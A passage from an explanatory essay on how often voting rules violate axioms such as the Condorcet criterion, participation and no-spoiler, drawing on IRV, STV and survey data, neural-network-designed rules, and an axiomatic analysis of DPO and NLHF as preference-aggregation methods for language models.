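| Chamberlin–Courant, pessimistic | 0 | 28 (2.6%) |

The search found a violation under at least one rule in 325 elections, or 30 percent. That figure combines all the rules tested. Scotland's own version of STV accounts for at most 149 of those elections, or 14 percent of all elections studied. The search could not try every set of ballots, so it may have missed a few violations.

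Some violations may be unavoidable under proportional representation. STV guarantees seats to any large enough group of voters who prefer the same candidates to all others. The required size depends on the total number of ballots, so removing other people's ballots can entitle a group to a seat. Graham-Squire and colleagues conjecture that no rule that gives this guarantee at STV's quota can satisfy either criterion.

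Incomplete rankings can also hide a no-show paradox under IRV. In Burlington's 2009 election for mayor, 1,289 people ranked only Kurt Wright. If 744 of them had stayed at home, Wright would have been eliminated instead of Andy Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Bob Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477. This does not count as a no-show paradox on the ballots as cast, because these voters ranked neither Montroll nor Kiss. But three quarters of the Wright supporters who gave a second choice chose Montroll. If the same was true of those who ranked only Wright, about 970 of them preferred Montroll to Kiss, and there was a paradox, because 744 of these could have got a better result by not voting.

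### Behaviour under another rule

Even complete ballots record only how people voted under the rule in use. Under Borda or a Condorcet method, voters might have ranked the candidates differently, parties might have nominated other people, and candidates might have run different campaigns.

The objection is especially serious for Borda. Ranking a rival second cannot hurt a voter's favourite under IRV, but under Borda it gives the rival a point. In Oakland, Resnick leads Hutchinson by 774 points under the pessimistic convention. If 775 of the 2,337 voters who ranked Hutchinson first and Resnick second had ranked only Hutchinson, Hutchinson would have won by a point. Resnick's supporters could have done the same in response, since 3,095 of them ranked Hutchinson second.

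The untreated Borda count rewards bullet votes, in which a voter ranks only one candidate. Fox and Bruyns warn that if enough voters responded to this incentive, the election would turn into a plurality vote. Recounting IRV ballots under Borda would miss this effect and could make Borda look better at electing compromise candidates than it would be in use.

The danger seems smaller for Condorcet methods. Flanigan and Volić report that these methods are slightly vulnerable to voters who shorten their ballots or insincerely rank strong rivals low, and that neither tactic is a problem for IRV.

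There is little direct evidence on how often people rank strategically, apart from Alaska's second House election of 2022, when Republicans hardly changed their behaviour. *Simpler Than You Think* quotes a 2024 study that concluded voters under IRV seem "neither sincere nor strategic" and are less certain about whom to support. If so, some rankings may reflect confusion more than honest preferences or tactics.

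*Simpler Than You Think* also measures the opportunities for strategy. In all 52 Alaska elections and 43 of the 54 in New York, the study found no way to make a losing candidate win with fewer extra ballots than by ranking that candidate first on all of them. In the other 11, using some of the extra ballots to support a rival could reduce the number needed. In New York's District 23, for example, one candidate needed extra ballots equal to 27.0 percent of the vote, but only 20.3 percent if about a tenth of them supported a rival. These figures suggest that elaborate tactics seldom reduce the number of ballots needed. They do not show that voters ranked sincerely, because the study looked only at adding ballots, not at changing existing ones.

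Graham-Squire and McCune cite simulations in which IRV gave voters much less reason than plurality or Borda to rank a compromise candidate first. IRV ballots may therefore be fairly good evidence of what voters prefer. They are weaker evidence of how a rule that rewards tactical voting more would perform, because voters might fill in their ballots differently under that rule.

Candidates may adapt too. After New York adopted IRV, the average winning margin in its primaries was 9.2 percentage points smaller in 2021 than in 2017. In Alaska, it was 11.4 points smaller in 2024 than in 2020. *Simpler Than You Think* does not claim that IRV caused this, since much else changed between those elections. But if IRV did make the races closer, recounting its ballots under plurality would not show what plurality elections are like.

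Survey ratings of parties, such as those Barbaro and Kurella used to look for majority cycles, avoid part of the problem. The ratings don't affect who wins, so respondents have nothing to gain by giving a rival a low rating. But the ratings still cover only the parties that ran under the existing rule, and the campaign or the result may have influenced what people think of them.

### Which elections are in the data

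Researchers can use only the ballots that officials release. Four cities (New York, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland) supplied 120 of the 182 elections in Graham-Squire and McCune's database. All 41 from New York took place in 2021, when the city first used IRV for its primaries. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters may divide along different lines than in a general election.

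A failure can also affect which later elections enter the data. Burlington repealed IRV after its 2009 mayoral election, and the database has no later election from the city. If other places also abandon IRV after a controversial result, the ballots will increasingly come from places where IRV has caused less trouble.

Researchers then choose which races to include. Leaving out races won by a first-round majority raises the measured failure rate, and keeping two-candidate races lowers it. McCune and Wilson reduced larger elections to three candidates because only 133 of their 401 American elections and 6 of their 325 Australian ones had exactly three. As they point out, this leaves more bullet votes than real three-candidate elections have. It could also remove a widely acceptable candidate with few first-place votes before the analysis begins.

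Ballots record preferences only among the candidates in that election. Alaska's primary sends only four candidates to the general election, so the Condorcet winner is the strongest of those four in head-to-head contests. Someone who lost the primary or never ran might have beaten them all. Ballots also don't record what non-voters wanted. In Portland, Oregon, in 2024, turnout was 64 to 66 percent in three of the city's districts but only 43 percent in District 1.

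## What follows from a low failure rate?

IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of 181 American elections, and Barbaro and Kurella found no robust majority cycle in 253 national elections. Voting theorists disagree about whether rare failures matter, and statistics can't settle that question, though they can be used to estimate how rare the failures are.

### Intervals for rare events

The usual margin of error, two standard errors on either side of the estimate, does not work when there are very few failures. For two failures in 181 elections, it runs from −0.4 to 2.7 percent, and for none in 253, it has zero width.

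An exact interval instead contains every true rate that fits the observed count reasonably well. If the true rate were 3.9 percent, 181 independent elections would produce two or fewer failures only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 0.13 percent, they would produce two or more only 2.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from 0.13 to 3.9 percent, and its upper end is about 30 times its lower end.

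When a sample contains no failures, researchers need to calculate only an upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance that 253 independent elections contain no cycle is (1 − *p*)²⁵³, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.2 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the surveys are compatible with any rate up to that limit. Counting the cycle in Peru's 2011 presidential election, which disappeared with weighting, raises the limit to 1.9 percent. To show with the same confidence that cycles occur in fewer than one in 1,000 elections, researchers would need about 3,000 elections without one.

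### Elections that resemble one another

These intervals assume that the elections are independent, but elections in the same place share voters, parties and rules. In the Netherlands, for example, D66 was the Condorcet winner in 2010, 2017 and 2021. We therefore learn less from three surveys in one country than from three in different countries.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with a design effect, the number by which they divide the sample size to find how many independent observations it is worth:

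$$\text{design effect}=1+\left(\frac{\sum_j m_j^2}{\sum_j m_j}-1\right)\rho$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of elections in place *j*, and ρ is the correlation between two elections in the same place. The 182 elections that Graham-Squire and McCune collected come from 24 places, and their design effect is 1 + 22.2ρ. Two failures are too few to estimate ρ. If ρ is 0.05, a failure in one election raises the chance of failure in another election in the same place from about 1 percent to 6 percent. The design effect is then 2.1, so the 182 elections give about as much information as 86 independent ones. One failure in 86, which is about the same rate as two in 182, gives an interval from 0.03 to 6.3 percent.

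Both failures came from places with few elections. The four cities that dominate the database had no Condorcet failures in 119 elections with a Condorcet winner, while the other places had two in 62, or 3.2 percent. Counting every place equally raises the average failure rate from 1.1 to 2.4 percent, mostly because one of Burlington's two elections was a failure.

Barbaro and Kurella's bootstrap addresses a different uncertainty, which comes from whom each survey happened to reach. In Germany in 2013, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats, and 772 preferred the reverse. The Social Democrats became the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of the redrawn samples, but no sample contained a cycle. The survey therefore leaves little doubt that a Condorcet winner existed, although it may not have been the Christian Democrats.

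Redrawing respondents produced 2.53 million profiles from the same 253 elections. The 10,000 German samples, for example, all involve the same parties after the same campaign. The limit of 1.2 percent is therefore still based on 253 elections.

A bootstrap could account for similarities between elections in the same place by resampling whole cities or countries, but this works poorly when failures are rare. If a researcher resamples the 24 American places, 12 percent of the samples will include neither Burlington nor Alaska, and so will contain no Condorcet failure.

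### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a state has held 1,000 IRV elections, and a candidate won a first-round majority in 550 of them. Of the other 450, 50 were close three-way races. IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in five of those 50 races and in none of the other elections.

| Elections counted | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Without a first-round majority | 450 | 5 | 1.1% |
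| With three close candidates | 50 | 5 | 10% |

All three rates are correct. The 0.5 percent rate helps predict how many failures the state will have in future if the mix of races stays the same. For a city that expects a close three-way race, the 10 percent rate is more relevant. Another state that uses the same rule but has 200 close three-way races in every 1,000 elections should expect 20 failures, or 2 percent. A low overall rate may therefore reflect a lack of close races more than any merit of the rule.

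The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of elections. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent per election, a city that holds 100 elections has a 39 percent chance of at least one failure.

Film ratings provide an extreme example of how a failure rate depends on its denominator. Brandt and colleagues tested the no-spoiler axiom on elections that other researchers had derived from Netflix users' ratings of films. Of about 11 million four-candidate elections, 54,650 had no Condorcet winner. Copeland's method violated the axiom in about 4,400 of these (8 percent), and Borda in 54,620 (99.9 percent). As a share of all 11 million elections, those violations are 0.04 percent for Copeland and 0.5 percent for Borda. Borda's overall rate could be higher, because it can also violate the axiom when there is a Condorcet winner, and Brandt and colleagues did not count those cases.

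A comparison of two rules should calculate both failure rates over the same elections. Fox and Bruyns found that all five of their Borda variants failed the Condorcet winner axiom more often than IRV, whose rate they give as 1.1 percent. They tested the variants on 419 elections, including some with a first-round majority, but their IRV rate matches the one from Graham-Squire and McCune, who excluded such elections. If IRV had only the two known failures among the 419, its rate would be about 0.5 percent, and its advantage over the Borda variants would be larger.

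### Can a rare failure disqualify a rule?

Felsenthal argues that some failures are so serious that a rule should be rejected if they are possible at all, "regardless of the probability". He lists four of these "cardinal sins":

- electing a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate
- electing a candidate whom a majority ranks last
- not electing a candidate whom a majority ranks first
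- violating monotonicity

For other paradoxes, Felsenthal does take likelihood into account. For example, he is more tolerant of a failure that occurs only when there is a majority cycle than of the same failure when there is a Condorcet winner.

Of the 17 procedures he surveyed, 14, including plurality, Borda and IRV, can produce at least one cardinal sin. The exceptions are Black's, Copeland's and Kemeny's methods. Kemeny's method finds the group ranking that agrees with the most head-to-head preferences on the ballots and elects its top candidate.

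Plassmann and Tideman think the debate should focus on how often paradoxes occur. They argue that a severe paradox is a weak objection to a rule if it is rare enough, and that a milder one can be a strong objection if it is common. In their simulated elections with at least 1,000 voters, Borda failed to elect a majority's first choice in at most one election in 2,500, while anti-plurality failed in about one in 34. Felsenthal's standard rules out both, but Plassmann and Tideman consider the failure a minor problem for Borda and a sufficient reason never to use anti-plurality. Borda's failure rate rises to about 2 percent with 11 voters, so the problem may matter in a committee even if it hardly matters in a city election.

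MaxiMin can elect a Condorcet loser, and in 1977 Fishburn called Condorcet methods with this kind of flaw "dubious". Brandt and colleagues use the same reasoning to reply that electing a Condorcet loser is too unlikely to be a serious argument against these methods. It never happened in the 11 million Netflix elections, but these reuse the same users and films, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

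The disagreement affects which rules people recommend. Felsenthal rejects MaxiMin because it can elect a candidate whom a majority ranks last. He also rejects Nanson's method, one of the two that Plassmann and Tideman rate best, because it can violate monotonicity.

It is doubtful that there is a wide consensus behind Felsenthal's list of cardinal sins, though he says there seems to be one. Plassmann and Tideman deny that there is any paradox that voting theorists agree should rule out a method. They describe a 2010 workshop where 22 specialists voted on which rules they would approve for electing a mayor. Ten approved of IRV and 15 approved of approval voting, which lets voters support as many candidates as they like, although both rules can produce a paradox on Felsenthal's list.

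A better argument for disqualification is that some rules avoid these failures completely, so even a small risk needs some benefit to justify it. But those rules have drawbacks too. Felsenthal acknowledges that Copeland's method produces more ties and that Kemeny's is harder to explain to voters. Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting still depends on how often the failures occur.

### Weighing rarity by stakes

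Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that most of IRV's failures are of little practical concern, but add that its good record would matter less if a failure occurred in an election for a very important office. Their example is Maine, which uses IRV to award its electoral votes for president.

One way to combine rarity and stakes is to multiply the failure rate by the harm each failure does. Suppose a failure does 1 unit of harm in a city council election and 1,000 units in a presidential election, and the failure rate is 1 percent in both. Over four years, the expected harm is 2 units from 200 council elections and 10 units from one presidential election. Felsenthal's position is equivalent to treating the harm from a cardinal sin as unlimited, so that no failure rate above zero is acceptable.

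The result depends on the estimated rate. With one presidential election every four years, the interval of 0.13 to 3.9 percent means anything from one Condorcet failure in 3,000 years to one in 100. This range assumes that presidential elections resemble the mostly local ones in the database. Presidential elections may have fewer close three-way races, although a strong third candidate would change that. A failure in Maine would change who becomes president only if the national result depended on the state's four electoral votes.

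The harm may also grow faster than the electorate. Xia imagines that everyone complains about a violation on social media and every complaint annoys everyone who sees it. The total harm then grows with the square of the number of voters, *n*. Even if the chance of a violation falls as 1/√*n*, the expected harm per person grows as √*n*.

### What a rate cannot settle

A failure rate cannot show that an axiom is worth satisfying. Nurmi (2020), in *The Incidence of Some Voting Paradoxes Under Domain Restrictions*, points out that calling the Condorcet winner the obvious winner assumes that majority rule always leads to the correct outcome and that a candidate who wins every head-to-head contest is best for society. Both assumptions are controversial.

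Barbaro and Kurella give an example in which 60 percent of voters rank the candidates ABC and 40 percent rank them BCA. A is the Condorcet winner because a majority ranks it first, but the other 40 percent rank it last. B is the Borda winner, and nobody ranks it last. In the survey data, 6.6 percent of Borda winners were not Condorcet winners. A supporter of Condorcet methods would count these cases as failures of Borda, but a supporter of Borda could count them as failures of Condorcet methods.

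A failure rate of zero cannot prove that a rule always satisfies an axiom, because the next profile may be a counterexample. Only a proof can do that. But if a rule is proven to fail only on certain profiles, measuring how often those profiles occur gives an upper limit on its failure rate, without anyone having to count its failures. Nurmi notes that MaxiMin can elect a Condorcet loser only when there is no Condorcet winner, so its violation rate cannot exceed the share of elections without a Condorcet winner. If the surveys are representative and ties are negligible, that share is at most about 1.2 percent in national elections.

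Failure rates also don't show how much weight each axiom deserves. Suppose one rule violates monotonicity in 1 percent of elections and the no-spoiler axiom in 4 percent, while another violates them in 3 and 1 percent. The second rule is better if the axioms have equal weight, with a total of 4 against 5, but the first is better if monotonicity counts double, with 6 against 7.

Counting how many axioms a rule can violate has the same problem. In Felsenthal's survey, plurality and Borda are each open to six of the 14 paradoxes, the fewest of any procedure. He still prefers Copeland's and Kemeny's methods, which are each open to seven, because some paradoxes are special cases of others and some are much more serious than others.

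### When two axioms conflict

Xia presents a proof of Moulin's theorem that the Condorcet winner axiom conflicts with participation when there are four or more candidates. The proof begins with one profile and shows that any choice of winner eventually leads to a violation. At one point, the rule has elected A, and three voters with the ranking BDCA leave. They rank A last and would gain by leaving if anyone else won, so participation requires that A still win. But without these voters C is the Condorcet winner, so the Condorcet winner axiom requires that C win.

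A study that tested only the Condorcet winner axiom would give every Condorcet method a perfect record, and a study that tested only participation would do the same for Borda.

Borda always satisfies participation and Condorcet methods always satisfy the Condorcet criterion, so comparing them requires failure rates for both axioms. In Xia's PrefLib profiles, Borda failed the Condorcet criterion 7.6 percent of the time, and no rule failed participation more than 0.6 percent of the time. On these figures alone, Borda is preferable to a Condorcet method only if a participation failure is more than 12 times as bad as a Condorcet failure.

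That ratio applies only to these profiles and to single voters who stay home. Counting groups of voters would raise the rate of participation failures and lower the ratio. Adding candidates might do the same, since Brandt and colleagues found that it makes no-show paradoxes more common under Condorcet methods.

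## Can violation rates be used to choose or design a voting rule?

Anyone comparing two rules on two axioms has to decide how much worse one kind of failure is than the other. A dozen axioms require many such decisions, and averaging the violation rates seems to avoid them. Caiata and colleagues test 14 existing rules for electing committees against 13 axioms and score each rule by its mean violation rate. They also train neural networks, which learn a task from examples, to score better than the existing rules.

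### What an average leaves out

Seven of the 13 axioms protect candidates with broad support. For example, the committee version of the Condorcet winner axiom requires a rule to elect a group of the right size if every member beats every candidate outside the group head to head. The other six protect minorities. Under Dummett's condition, for example, if two fifths of the voters share the same two favourites in a five-seat election, both must be elected.

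These aims can conflict. In one of Caiata and colleagues' examples, ten voters fill five seats. Six voters have the same five favourites, while the other four all rank A and B highest. The Condorcet axiom requires every seat to go to the majority's favourites, but Dummett's condition requires electing A and B. Of the 13 axioms on the list, the majority's committee breaks three and the only committee that meets Dummett's condition breaks four, so the majority's committee has the lower average violation rate. But one of those four axioms forbids electing anyone whom at least half of the voters rank last, which rules out A. Without that axiom, the two committees would tie. The result therefore depends on which axioms happen to be on the list, even though whether a majority should take every seat depends on what the committee is for.

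Overlapping axioms also distort the average. If all voters have the same favourites for the available seats and a rule elects a different committee, it breaks at least seven of the 13 axioms. Caiata and colleagues identify six "root" axioms from which the other seven usually follow, so when a rule breaks a less demanding axiom, that failure is often counted several times.

The average also excludes every axiom that can only be tested by altering a profile. Monotonicity is one of these, so the average doesn't reflect the fact that STV can violate it while the committee version of Borda, which elects the candidates with the highest Borda scores, never does.

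### Training a network to break fewer axioms

Caiata and colleagues generated profiles of 50 voters and five to seven candidates from 16 voter models, including IC, IAC and several spatial models. For each profile, they checked every possible committee and recorded the one that violated the fewest axioms. They then trained neural networks to predict this committee from tables of totals, such as how many voters prefer each candidate to each of the others. A network scores each candidate, and the candidates with the highest scores win the seats. They trained each network on 25,000 profiles and tested it on another 25,000 from the same voter model.

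With seven candidates, the networks failed an average of 1.7 percent of checks, each of which tested one profile against one axiom. Borda had the lowest rate of the existing rules, 2.1 percent. No rule could have scored below 0.9 percent, because on some profiles every possible committee violates an axiom. The table gives these rates and the results for real profiles from PrefLib.

| Rule | Simulated, 5 candidates | Simulated, 7 candidates | PrefLib, 5 candidates | PrefLib, 6 candidates | PrefLib, 7 candidates |
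|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Neural networks | 0.6 | 1.7 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Borda | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| STV | 3.4 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The networks' lead on simulated profiles comes from a single axiom. With seven candidates, they violate the Condorcet winner axiom 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Borda. But they violate Dummett's condition more often than Borda does, at 6.1 percent compared with 4.4 percent. Without the Condorcet axiom, the mean violation rate is 1.3 percent for Borda, 1.6 percent for STV and 1.7 percent for the networks. Overlap between the axioms matters less here, since the networks still beat Borda on the six root axioms alone.

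On the real profiles, the networks did much worse than Borda and STV. With five candidates, their violation rate for the Condorcet axiom rose from 0.1 percent on simulated profiles to 42.8 percent on PrefLib. In 7.1 percent of cases they left out a candidate whom at least half of the voters ranked first, which Borda never did. Borda applies the same formula to every profile, but a network learns only from its training examples and may not choose sensibly when the votes follow a different pattern. Its low violation rate on simulated voters is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a real election.

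Part of the drop may come from a difference in training. In the simulated tests, Caiata and colleagues tested each network on the kind of voters it was trained on, but for PrefLib they used networks trained on a mixture of all 16 models. The real data also include only 15, 19 and 22 profiles for five, six and seven candidates. Borda's 1.5 percent represents about a dozen violations, so these profiles can't show whether Borda or STV is better. But the networks do much worse than both at every number of candidates.

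Caiata and colleagues say the networks generalise well because their violation rate on the seven-candidate profiles is below the 30.3 percent for committees picked at random. This is weak evidence, since 11 of the 14 existing rules have lower violation rates than the networks on those profiles. PrefLib has too few suitable profiles to train networks on real votes instead. Caiata and colleagues published a version of the paper at AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026, and its abstract no longer mentions neural networks.

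*Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) also trained networks to satisfy axioms directly. The networks learned rules that differ substantially from existing ones and often satisfy the axioms better. The study also found that highly accurate networks can still markedly violate anonymity, the requirement to treat all voters alike. Caiata and colleagues' networks avoid this problem because they receive only totals, which don't distinguish one voter from another.

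A simpler way to design a rule is to adjust the points in the Borda count. Caiata and colleagues had a computer try 1,000 small changes to the points, looking for a lower mean violation rate. For seven candidates and one seat, the search produced 1, 0.69, 0.51, 0.30, 0.08, 0.05 and 0 points, which lowered the rate from 1.0 to 0.8 percent. They measured this small gain only on simulated profiles. But anyone can recount an election by hand under such a rule, unlike with a neural network.

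### Spoilers in committee elections

The average leaves out the no-spoiler axiom, among others. McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, tested this axiom for committees by removing one losing candidate at a time and checking whether the winners changed. They used 999 Scottish council elections and three models: IC, IAC and a spatial model on a line. To compare the models with real votes, they also took every possible set of five candidates from each Scottish election, which gave 79,428 smaller elections.

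The table shows the percentage of elections with a spoiler when voters may leave candidates unranked. All columns except the last are for five candidates and three seats. Under bloc voting, each voter supports as many top choices as there are seats. The single non-transferable vote counts only first choices, and sequential IRV fills one seat at a time by IRV. Borda gives unranked candidates no points.

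| Rule | IC | IAC | Line | Scottish, five candidates | Scottish, as held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc voting | 47.1 | 44.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Single non-transferable vote | 40.4 | 35.6 | 20.9 | 3.6 | 11.0 |
| Borda | 18.1 | 17.9 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Sequential IRV | 21.1 | 19.7 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| STV | 16.2 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

Someone choosing a rule by its spoiler rate would reject bloc voting under IC or IAC but choose it under a model that places voters and candidates on a line. As with single-winner rules, the result depends heavily on the model. The Scottish five-candidate elections resemble none of the three models, and McCune and Wilson conclude that the models describe real voters poorly.

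STV's spoiler rate of 4.9 percent in the elections as held is higher than the 1 to 2 percent that studies have found for IRV in single-seat elections. McCune and Wilson suspect the rate is higher because a spoiler has to change only one of several winners. In Edinburgh's Ward 5 in 2022, Bandel won the last of the four seats but would have lost it if any one of the six losing candidates had been removed.

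How the rules rank on the Scottish ballots also depends on how blanks are treated. When McCune and Wilson extended short ballots to match similar longer ones, the violation rate rose from 7.0 to 30.3 percent for bloc voting, from 2.8 to 14.5 percent for sequential IRV and from 4.9 to 10.6 percent for STV. Sequential IRV went from the best of the five rules to the second worst. Most Scottish voters rank fewer candidates than there are seats, and under bloc voting, removing a candidate they left unranked does not affect their ballot. The low rate for bloc voting may therefore reflect habits that voters formed under STV.

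McCune and Wilson also looked for rules with fewer spoilers. They tried many on the Scottish ballots and present the two that did best, each with a spoiler in only four of the 999 elections (0.4 percent):

- **Elimination.** This rule eliminates candidates as IRV does, but stops when the number left equals the number of seats.
- **Head-to-head.** This rule finds the smallest group, at least as large as the committee, whose members all beat everyone outside it. If the group is too large, the members with the worst head-to-head results drop out.

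The 0.4 percent is probably too low, because McCune and Wilson used the same ballots to select the rules and to measure their spoiler rates. Ballots from another country would be a fairer test. Even small changes to the Scottish data raise the rates. The head-to-head rule has a spoiler in 2.5 percent of elections with the extended ballots, and the elimination rule has a spoiler in 2.8 percent if every election fills two seats.

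### Choosing a rule by its consistency

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose a procedure that uses axioms only to draw up a list of acceptable rules. It then chooses the rule on the list that gives the most consistent results. A coin toss assigns each voter to one of two groups, and every rule ranks the candidates separately for each group. The procedure picks the rule whose two rankings differ least on average over many such splits:

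$$\text{chosen rule}=\underset{F}{\arg\min}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(F(P_1),F(P_2)\big)\big]$$

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two groups' profiles, and *d* is the number of pairs of candidates that the two rankings put in opposite orders, plus one half for each pair tied in either ranking.

Suppose ten voters rank the candidates ABC, ten ACB and ten BCA. Under plurality, A has 20 first places, B has 10 and C has none. Most random groups reproduce this order, so the average disagreement is only about 0.07 pairs out of three. Under anti-plurality, all three candidates tie with ten last places each. A candidate who leads another in one group therefore trails by the same amount in the other group, and the average disagreement is at least 1.5 pairs. The procedure chooses plurality because its average disagreement is lower.

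Berker and colleagues applied the procedure to 25 American IRV elections from 2008 to 2012, using ten random splits for each. In 21 of them, at least one rule had no disagreement, but which rule did so varied between elections. IRV was the least consistent rule in at least three. However, this measure includes the order of the losing candidates, which doesn't affect who takes office.

A consistent rule can also violate an axiom consistently. In a large electorate, plurality can put the same candidate first in nearly every random group of voters even when someone else is the Condorcet winner. Berker and colleagues did find that the most consistent rule came closest to the correct ranking when they simulated voters as noisy judges of it, but an election, where voters want different things, may have no correct ranking.

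Restricting the list of acceptable rules can prevent some failures. If the list contains only Condorcet methods, the procedure always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. But the procedure may violate monotonicity even if every rule on the list satisfies it, because moving a candidate up some ballots can change which rule the procedure chooses, and the new rule may rank that candidate lower. Berker and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid this if it treats all voters alike and has a natural symmetry, meaning that reversing every ballot makes it choose the mirror image of the original rule, such as anti-plurality instead of plurality. They also found that this failure is typically rare in simulated and real profiles.

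### Axioms for training language models

Developers train language models partly on people's rankings of alternative responses. People disagree, so the training method has to combine their preferences, much as a voting rule does. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, study two such methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF). Each begins with the probability ρ(*x*) that the model gives response *x*, and produces a new probability π(*x*):

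$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(x)\propto\rho(x)\,u_x^{1/\beta}\qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{NLHF}}(x)\propto\rho(x)\,e^{\,m_x(\pi)/(2\tau)}$$

DPO gives each response a strength *u*, chosen so that $u_x/(u_x+u_y)$ fits the share of people who prefer *x* to *y* as well as possible. NLHF uses $m_x(\pi)$, the average margin by which people prefer *x* to a response drawn from the new probabilities. Higher values of β and τ keep the model closer to its starting point.

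Holliday and colleagues tested three axioms. Monotonicity requires that a response not become less likely when someone ranks it higher. Involvement requires that a response not become less likely when a person who ranks it first is added, or more likely when a person who ranks it last is added. Commutativity requires that training on two batches of rankings give the same result in either order. The rankings came from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of 1,399 profices in which an average of about 17 people ranked four responses. The starting probabilities came from three existing language models. For monotonicity and involvement, they counted a violation if one person's ranking moved a probability the wrong way by at least 0.01.

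DPO provably never violates monotonicity. NLHF violated it in at most 1.8 percent of the profiles, and in none when τ was 0.1 or more. Both methods violated involvement, NLHF in up to 2.6 percent of profiles and DPO in up to 2.0 percent. In the most extreme case, adding a person who ranked a response last raised its probability under DPO from 0.07 to more than 0.99. The methods differ most clearly on commutativity, which DPO always satisfies but NLHF violated in at least 18 to 21 percent of profiles at τ = 0.01, depending on the model.

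The rates for monotonicity and involvement are low partly because they count all profiles, including the majority in which no single person could move any probability by 0.01. Among the profiles where someone could, the violation rate for monotonicity reached 8 percent under NLHF, and the rate for involvement reached 18 percent under NLHF and 22 percent under DPO. Holliday and colleagues consider these rates more relevant, since rare violations offer little reassurance if they are rare only because one person can seldom change the probabilities much.

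They also show that a method based on Borda scores satisfies all three axioms, but they don't conclude that developers should abandon DPO or NLHF. One view is that violations matter only if they are frequent. Another is that any violation suggests a flaw in the principle a method uses to combine preferences, which casts doubt on its results even when it breaks no axiom. On that view, a low violation rate is not enough to recommend a method.

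## Does testing axioms give people reason to trust a collective decision?

People may distrust an election result because they think that officials miscounted the ballots, that the voting rule lacks a property its supporters claim for it, that the rule fails too often, or that it chose the wrong winner this time. Addressing each doubt requires different evidence.

### The count, the rule, its record and the result

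Recounts and audits check whether the ballots were counted correctly. Axiom tests cannot replace them, because the tests take the recorded ballots as given. After Alaskans voted in 2024 on whether to repeal IRV, a recount confirmed that repeal had lost by 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230 (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). When a race is less close, officials can use a risk-limiting audit. They draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported result until the evidence for that result is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand.

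A proof establishes a property of the voting rule itself. For example, the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, as *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) notes. When ballots are complete, a candidate's Borda score is the number of times voters rank that candidate above an opponent. With *n* voters and *m* candidates, a Condorcet loser gets fewer than *n*/2 votes against each of the *m* − 1 opponents. The loser's score is therefore below the average of *n*(*m* − 1)/2, so another candidate must score higher.

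Computer programs called proof assistants can check every step of such an argument. Formal verification uses similar methods to prove that counting software follows the definition of a voting rule. But officials still have to run the software with the right settings, and no theorem about IRV can reveal a wrong one. In a 2022 IRV election in Oakland, a wrong setting put a losing candidate in office.

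Violation rates measure how often a voting rule has violated an axiom. IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of the 181 American elections that Graham-Squire and McCune could test. A city can use that figure when deciding whether to adopt IRV.

People can judge a particular result by testing the axioms on the ballots from that election. In Alaska's August 2022 election, officials followed the rule and IRV had a good record elsewhere, but more voters preferred Nick Begich to the winner, Mary Peltola, than the reverse. Someone who thinks the Condorcet winner should win has a reason to object to that result, even if such results are rare. That objection doesn't apply to the November election, when Peltola was the Condorcet winner.

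Researchers have also developed ways to justify the choice of a committee. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) gives voters imaginary budgets and works out how they could have spent them on the elected candidates they approve of. If a losing candidate's supporters have little money left, they already have their share of the committee, but if they have a lot left, they may be underrepresented.

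A result can pass an axiom test and still be in dispute. Gooding (2026) reports in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* that Peltola won Alaska's 2026 Senate race with 144,486 first choices to 131,965 for the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan. She had 50.14 percent of first choices, so she was the Condorcet winner and removing losing candidates could not have changed the result. Even if all of the roughly 11,700 voters who chose other candidates had preferred Sullivan to Peltola, she would have won by about 800 votes.

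The dispute was about who was on the ballot. One of the other candidates was a retired teacher also named Dan Sullivan. The New York Times reported that operatives aligned with Peltola had helped recruit candidates to weaken the senator, which Peltola and the teacher denied. Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026) reports that state and federal authorities opened criminal investigations. The senator accepted the certified result but said that questions remained. An axiom test can show that the extra candidates did not change the winner on the ballots as cast, but not whether anyone recruited them improperly or whether they affected the campaign.

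### Which results do people consider fair?

An axiom test is unlikely to reassure people who don't share the standard behind the axiom. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) asked 405 Swiss students to choose for groups of five people. The students saw how the five ranked the options, which appeared only as abstract symbols. In the main part of the experiment, the options were ways of dividing five tasks among online workers. A quarter of the students had a real group, and their choices could determine which task each worker did.

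In one case, two workers ranked the options A, B, C and three ranked them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner because a majority ranked it first. Only 13 percent of the students chose C, while 86 percent chose A, which nobody ranked last.

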